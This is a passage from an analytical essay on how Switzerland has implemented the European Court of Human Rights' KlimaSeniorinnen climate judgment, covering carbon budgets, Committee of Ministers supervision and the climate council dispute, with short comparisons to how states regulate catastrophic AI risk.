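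California, New York and South Korea all use the 10²⁶ threshold. This is a serious weakness because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. The EU's lower threshold covers more models.

### How would the Court judge Britain and Switzerland?

The table compares these laws, as they stood in early December 2026, with the AI versions of the Court's requirements. It includes only rules that address catastrophic risk. "Weakly" means that something relevant exists but is slight or depends on goodwill. The table omits the federal bills because none is law.

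| Jurisdiction | Limits and interim targets (a, b) | Evidence (c) | Updating (d) | Timely, binding rules (e) | Public information and participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| United Kingdom | No | Weakly | Weakly | No | Partly |
| Switzerland | No | No | No | No | Weakly |
| California (not bound) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| New York, from January 2027 (not bound) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
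| China (not bound) | Only for content | Partly | Partly | Partly | Weakly |
| South Korea (not bound) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Weakly |

Britain and Switzerland appear to do badly in the table, but a verdict is hard to predict. Paragraph 551 of the judgment requires an overall assessment of the five requirements, and the judges did not say how much weight each one carries.

No government in the table has set a limit on catastrophic risk. If hardly any member state has one either, the Court would have to rule against nearly all of them or treat the requirement as premature. It would probably treat it as premature, since it often gives European states more freedom when they have no common practice. The outcome would then depend on the table's other columns.

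It is unclear whether Britain's expertise can make up for its missing law. The judges might give the government credit for building one of the world's best testing institutes and publishing its warnings. But both the climate standard and the ordinary one start from a duty to have binding rules, and the institute can examine a model only if the company agrees. Britain's information arguably makes its position worse, because a government that knew less could plead uncertainty more convincingly.

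Switzerland has a weaker record than Britain but could also have achieved less. A court that counted failures would criticise Switzerland first. But if it asked which state had neglected measures with a real prospect of reducing the danger, Britain would fare worse, because Google DeepMind is in London.

The date of the assessment could matter as much as any of this. The judges assessed Swiss law as it stood on a single day, before the new Climate Act came into force. If they assessed British AI law today, the cyber bill would count for little. If Parliament passes the bill and ministers use it to impose real duties on developers, the same complaint could fail a few years later.

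## Has the judgment changed Swiss climate policy?

Binding Swiss emissions targets for the years up to 2030 took effect in January 2025, nine months after the judgment. The lack of such targets had counted most against Switzerland in the case. Parliament had passed them before the European Court of Human Rights announced its ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted them. The government has since explained its climate policy to the Council of Europe in much more detail, but it has not tightened its targets in response to the case, and it has refused to set up the independent monitoring body that the Council suggested. The case was still open in December 2026.

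### Who makes a state carry out a judgment?

Article 46 of the Convention requires a state to abide by the final judgment in any case to which it is a party. *KlimaSeniorinnen* therefore binds only Switzerland, although the Court would presumably read Article 8 the same way in a case against another member state.

Switzerland paid the association's costs on time. The association did not ask the Swiss courts to reopen its case, and protecting its members depends on the country's climate policy as a whole. Switzerland still had to change that policy, and the judges gave few instructions on how. In paragraph 657 they reasoned that Switzerland, with the help of the Committee of Ministers, was "better placed than the Court to assess the specific measures to be taken".

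The members of the Committee of Ministers are usually the governments' ambassadors in Strasbourg, who meet four times a year to supervise judgments. They read reports from the government concerned and comments from applicants and campaign groups, then adopt a decision that may praise the state, question it or ask it to do more. They cannot fine the state or change its laws. They rely mostly on peer pressure, which works best on governments that care about their reputation.

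If a state refuses to comply, the Committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to start infringement proceedings. The Court then decides whether the state has failed to carry out the judgment. The Committee first used this power in 2017 against Azerbaijan, which had kept the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov in prison. Azerbaijan released him the next year. In 2022 the Committee used it against Turkey over the imprisonment of the philanthropist Osman Kavala. The Court ruled against Turkey that July, but Kavala was still in prison three years later.

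In both of those cases, anyone could see whether the state had complied, because the man was either in prison or free. Infringement proceedings over how to calculate a carbon budget would be much harder to win, and the Committee did not mention such proceedings in either of its 2025 decisions on Switzerland. Its members also have a reason to be lenient, since each represents a government whose climate policy might fail the same test.

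### Switzerland asks to close the case

In June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted non-binding declarations that accused the Court of judicial activism and asked the government to tell the Committee of Ministers that Switzerland saw no need for further action. The declarations showed how little support a stricter climate law would have had. An early commentary from Columbia Law School called the authorities' first responses "missteps". Two days after the second chamber voted, the Committee of Ministers decided to supervise the case under a stricter procedure than usual, according to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2024).

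The government was more polite than parliament but reached a similar conclusion. On 28 August 2024 it said it remained committed to the Convention system but criticised the Court's interpretation of the Convention in climate matters. It maintained that Switzerland already met the judgment's requirements for climate policy. International IDEA records that the government also opposed letting more associations bring climate cases.

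That autumn it sent the Committee an "action report". As Başak Çali explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space, Take 2*, a government submits an action plan if it still has work to do, and an action report if it thinks it has finished and wants the Committee to end its supervision.

In the report, the government relied mainly on new laws. It repeated its argument that there is no agreed method for determining a carbon budget, which the judges had already rejected. It added that during the Paris Agreement negotiations, Switzerland itself had proposed agreeing on emissions targets for each country, but other states had not accepted the idea.

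The association, three groups of campaign organisations and Switzerland's national human rights institution wrote to the Committee to object. Greenpeace International and its partners calculated that Switzerland's planned emissions would exhaust even the most lenient budget they considered before the end of 2032. They warned that accepting the Swiss approach would set a bad precedent, because the world would miss the 1.5°C limit if every country copied it.

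### What did the Committee decide in 2025?

The Committee did not close the case. On 6 March 2025, it noted "with interest" that Switzerland had filled gaps in its legislation and evaluated a first carbon budget (Council of Europe, 2025). But it asked the government to demonstrate further that its method relied on "a quantification, through a carbon budget or otherwise" of national emissions limits.

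Çali welcomed this as a landmark decision that upheld the authority of the judgment. Pranav Ganesan, commenting on Çali's article, was less sure. He compared the Committee to a teacher who rejects a pupil's answer for not showing the working, and asked whether Switzerland could simply defend the same figure again.

Switzerland more or less did. In Office fédéral de la justice's *Informations complémentaires* (2025), sent in June, the Swiss justice office set out the calculation. The country emitted 55.24 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1990, leaving out land use and international aviation and shipping. The law requires average emissions from 2021 to 2030 to be 35% below that level, so ten years of permitted emissions come to:

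55.24 × 0.65 × 10 ≈ 359 million tonnes

The required cuts average 64% for 2031 to 2040, which allows another 199 million tonnes, and 89% for 2041 to 2050, which allows another 61 million. The total for 2021 to 2050 is about 620 million tonnes. The earlier Swiss figure of 660 million was higher only because it also covered 2020.

The calculation is correct but, like the earlier figure, it follows entirely from the targets. The justice office acknowledged that the main study behind the targets examined whether they were technically and economically feasible, not whether they were a fair share of the global effort. On fairness, it argued separately that the global cut recognised as necessary by states at the UN climate talks, 60% from 2019 levels by 2035, would correspond to a Swiss cut of about 62.5% from the 1990 level. The 65% that Switzerland has promised exceeds this by a rather small margin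 for one of the world's richest countries.

The Committee nevertheless dropped the point. In its decision of 17 September (Council of Europe, 2025), it noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". It "strongly welcomed" the country's legal framework and saw no need to keep examining adaptation or procedural safeguards, over which the Court had found no violation. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2025) complained that the Committee was no longer insisting on a budget compatible with 1.5°C. The association later said the Committee did not think it could settle how to calculate such a budget because the question was so complex.

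The September decision also described Switzerland's discretion more loosely than the judgment had. The Committee referred to "the wide margin of appreciation afforded under Article 8", but the Court had granted a wide margin only for the choice of means, and a carbon budget helps to determine the aims. A phrase in a diplomatic text does not change the law, but this one is consistent with the Committee's decision to leave the method to Switzerland.

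A government can therefore satisfy the Committee, at least for now, with a figure derived from its own plans, but the Court could take a stricter view in a new case.

### Will Switzerland meet its 2030 target?

Once the law was in place, the dispute turned to whether Switzerland would comply with it. The revised CO₂ Act requires emissions in 2030 to be at least 50% below the 1990 level. The government expected domestic measures to cut emissions by about 37% and planned to pay for projects abroad to make up the other 13 percentage points. Switzerland would then emit nearly 35 million tonnes at home in 2030 and subtract about 7 million tonnes for reductions abroad.

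In October 2025, Reto Burkard, the head of the climate division at the Swiss environment office, told a conference in Bern that "we will miss our 2030 climate targets – and massively so". KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz submitted a newspaper report of the speech to the Committee in its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9*, dated February 2026. According to the newspaper, Switzerland needed 34 million tonnes of reductions from foreign projects but had obtained only 13,649 tonnes, or 0.04%, from one project in Thailand and one in Ghana. Burkard hoped to triple or quadruple the number of certificates by the end of the year, but even four times as many would have covered only 0.16% of the reductions needed.

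This is strong evidence for the association because it comes from the official responsible for the policy rather than a campaigner. It bears directly on requirement (c), which concerns evidence of progress. But Burkard did not endorse the association's whole case. He blamed parliament for choosing weak measures and said the country did not need more targets. He wanted measures that voters would accept and that could get through parliament.

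That makes it uncertain how much a stricter carbon budget in the law would have achieved. It would have made Switzerland's failure look worse, but it would not have persuaded parliament to tax petrol. However, a government that never calculates its carbon budget can more easily present a missed target as a minor problem.

### The argument over a climate council

In its September 2025 decision, the Committee also invited Switzerland "to consider the opportunity of establishing an independent national body" to monitor its climate policy and make recommendations. Several European countries have such a body. Britain's Climate Change Committee, for example, advises on carbon budgets and reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government has to respond.

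Switzerland used to have a similar body, an external committee of experts that advised the authorities on climate policy from 1996 until the end of 2021. The government ended the committee's mandate, mainly because of public procurement rules and to avoid duplicating other bodies' work.

Campaigners tried to show how an independent expert council could work. Greenpeace International commissioned a report from Alina Averchenkova of the London School of Economics, who found that such bodies had become central to climate policy, according to Greenpeace Schweiz. The Grantham Research Institute's *Submission to the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe* (2026) updates her report. The association also presented a legal opinion on how a council could fit into the Swiss political system.

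On 30 September 2026, the Swiss government informed the Committee that it would not create one. Instead, according to Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026), the government and the environment minister would meet regularly with ProClim, a scientific network that the state already supports. The government would also consider making the rules on evaluating climate policy more precise for the period after 2030.

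The government has a reasonable legal defence. The judges never required a climate council. Such a body is a means of monitoring policy, so whether to create one falls within the state's wide margin of appreciation. The Committee had only invited Switzerland to consider one. Swiss law already requires the government to evaluate its measures, usually through outside studies, and the federal audit office examines individual programmes. An annual inventory records the country's emissions.

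But none of these arrangements does quite the same job as a council. The inventory shows what has already happened, and the audit office looks at one programme at a time. Cordelia Bähr, the association's lead lawyer, argues that a council would add knowledge and also check the whole policy independently and continuously. For example, the clearest public warning that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target came from an official speaking at a conference. A council could have been obliged to give that warning and propose a remedy.

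Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, see the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance that began when the Court delivered the judgment. The pattern is real, but Switzerland has answered the Committee's questions and met its deadlines. It has resisted mostly by insisting that its existing measures are enough.

### The decision of December 2026

The Committee considered the case for the third time in December 2026 and published its decision on the 4th. La Télé's *La Suisse sommée de clarifier ses intentions climatiques* (2026) reports that the Committee again declined to close the case and set the next review for December 2027 at the latest. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026), the Committee saw some risk that Switzerland would not fully meet its 2030 targets, and asked how it intended to meet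 them and what corrections it planned.

The Committee welcomed an external expert report that Switzerland had commissioned on its climate policy. Südostschweiz reports that the Committee asked the government to set out concrete steps to make its existing monitoring effective. According to the press accounts, the Committee did not repeat its invitation to set up a council.

Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026) presents the Committee's decision as a further reprimand, and the Committee did ask for more on the 2030 target. But the government can still choose how to monitor its policy, and it has another year to answer, which will leave only three years before the end of 2030.

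The main disagreements now look like this:

| Issue | Swiss government | Association | Committee of Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets for 2025 to 2030 | In force since January 2025 | Accepts that the gap is closed | Welcomed the new laws |
| Limit on total emissions | 620 million tonnes from 2021 to 2050 | A projection, not a fair budget | Accepted that Switzerland could choose its method |
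| Meeting the 2030 target | Cuts at home and purchases abroad | Expects a large shortfall | Sees a risk and wants an explanation |
| Independent monitoring | Strengthen existing arrangements | Create a climate council | Wants concrete steps |

### How much of this did the judgment cause?

Switzerland's main climate laws took effect after the judgment, but parliament had already passed them. It adopted the revised CO₂ Act on 15 March 2024, a month after the date on which the judges assessed Swiss law but more than three weeks before they delivered the judgment. Voters had approved the Climate Act in 2023, and it originated in a popular initiative that campaigners submitted in 2019. The Committee wrote in its September 2025 decision that Switzerland had adopted its framework "following the Court's judgment", but International IDEA's account of the dates shows that this is misleading.

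The government adopted some detailed regulations after the judgment, including a revision of the CO₂ Ordinance in April 2025, but it would have needed these anyway to apply the new laws. Switzerland's promise to cut emissions by 65% by 2035 also came after the judgment, but the Paris Agreement required the country to submit a new plan regardless.

The judgment is easier to connect with what Switzerland has told the Committee. Without the case, the government would have had little reason to convert its targets into an emissions total for 2021 to 2050 and defend the method in public. Supervision also forced it to explain how it monitors its policy and to respond to the proposal for a council. The external review that the Committee welcomed probably also resulted from the case. These steps make the policy easier to criticise, but they have not yet measurably reduced emissions.

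The association's list of unmet demands is longer. It wants Switzerland to publish a national carbon budget that is fair and compatible with 1.5°C, revise its targets to fit that budget, and provide evidence that it is on course to meet them. It also wants Switzerland to take fuller account of emissions from producing its imports. The judgment clearly supports the demand for evidence, but its support for the other demands is less clear because the judges accepted alternatives to a carbon budget and did not prescribe a formula for a fair share.

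Bluwstein (2026), in *The Trouble with Carbon Budgets, Offsets and Removals in Climate Litigation*, blames part of the difficulty on the judgment itself. In Bluwstein's reading, the judges endorsed a national budget and a state's responsibility for emissions abroad, but avoided the questions of carbon offsets and removing carbon dioxide from the air. Bluwstein calls the result an "implementation paradox". Under some strict formulas for fairness, Switzerland has already used up its share, so domestic cuts alone could not keep it within budget. It would have to rely on offsets or removals, on which the judges gave it no guidance.

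The finding of the other violation, over access to a court, has also led to little visible change. The Committee asked Switzerland to ensure that its courts have suitable procedures for climate cases. In its February 2026 list, the association cited only one relevant ruling. In December 2025, a court in Zug agreed to hear a climate lawsuit against Holcim, a cement company. Because the defendant is a company, the ruling does not show whether Swiss courts would now examine an association's complaint against the state.

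### Is this a normal result?

States are often slow to carry out the Strasbourg court's judgments. The Committee calls a judgment "leading" if it reveals a new problem in a country's law or practice. The European Implementation Network, which campaigns for states to comply, calculated in 2021 that nearly half of the leading judgments from the previous ten years had not been fully implemented. By one count, the figure for EU members alone was about 44% at the start of 2024.

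These percentages make states look somewhat worse than they are, because they include recent judgments that no government could have carried out yet. They also count a case as unfinished even if the state has done most of what was necessary. By this measure, it is not unusual for a case to still be open after two years and eight months.

The Committee may also close a case after only limited change. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), the Court held that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the Convention. British politicians resisted for years, and the Committee closed the case in 2018 after the government changed its guidance to let a small number of prisoners vote, mostly those on temporary release. If Switzerland's case ends similarly, the country could have better monitoring but the same targets.

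Counting closed cases may also miss a judgment's effects outside the formal process. Columbia Law School's *Defining Success in Climate Litigation* (2025) argues that litigation should also be judged by its effects on public debate, political pressure and activism. This is sensible, but those effects are hard to measure and may not all help the climate. Heri's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen* (2025) notes that Swiss reactions ranged from celebration to calls to leave the Convention system.

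The best evidence of influence abroad is the Bonaire ruling, in which a Dutch court applied the *KlimaSeniorinnen* framework. Three international courts also gave advisory opinions on climate change soon after the Strasbourg judgment, but these are weaker evidence because states had requested all three before it. The Inter-American Court did cite the Swiss case in its opinion.

One case cannot show how effective this kind of judgment is in general. Switzerland is rich, has strong institutions and normally carries out the Court's judgments, which should make compliance easier, but its voters can reject climate laws in a referendum, as they did in 2021. Its parliament had also just passed the most urgently needed law, so a country with no such law on the way would have been a better test of whether the Court can make a legislature act.

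### Could the Committee supervise AI policy?

The Committee has reviewed the Swiss case three times in 32 months, and the next review may be a year away. That pace suits climate policy better than AI policy, because a developer might replace its best model several times between two reviews. The Committee would also have less to check in an AI case. Switzerland has a legal target for 2030 and publishes its emissions every year, yet the Committee avoided deciding how large the country's carbon budget should be. If the Court found a state's AI rules inadequate without any agreed limit on risk, the Committee could see whether the state had passed a law but would struggle to judge whether the law made people safe enough. A government might then close the case with a law that looked adequate but changed little. The Committee could more easily check whether a state had given an independent body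 the legal right to test models and publish its conclusions, and that body could follow the technology between reviews. But the Committee cannot make a state create one, as its unsuccessful request to Switzerland shows.
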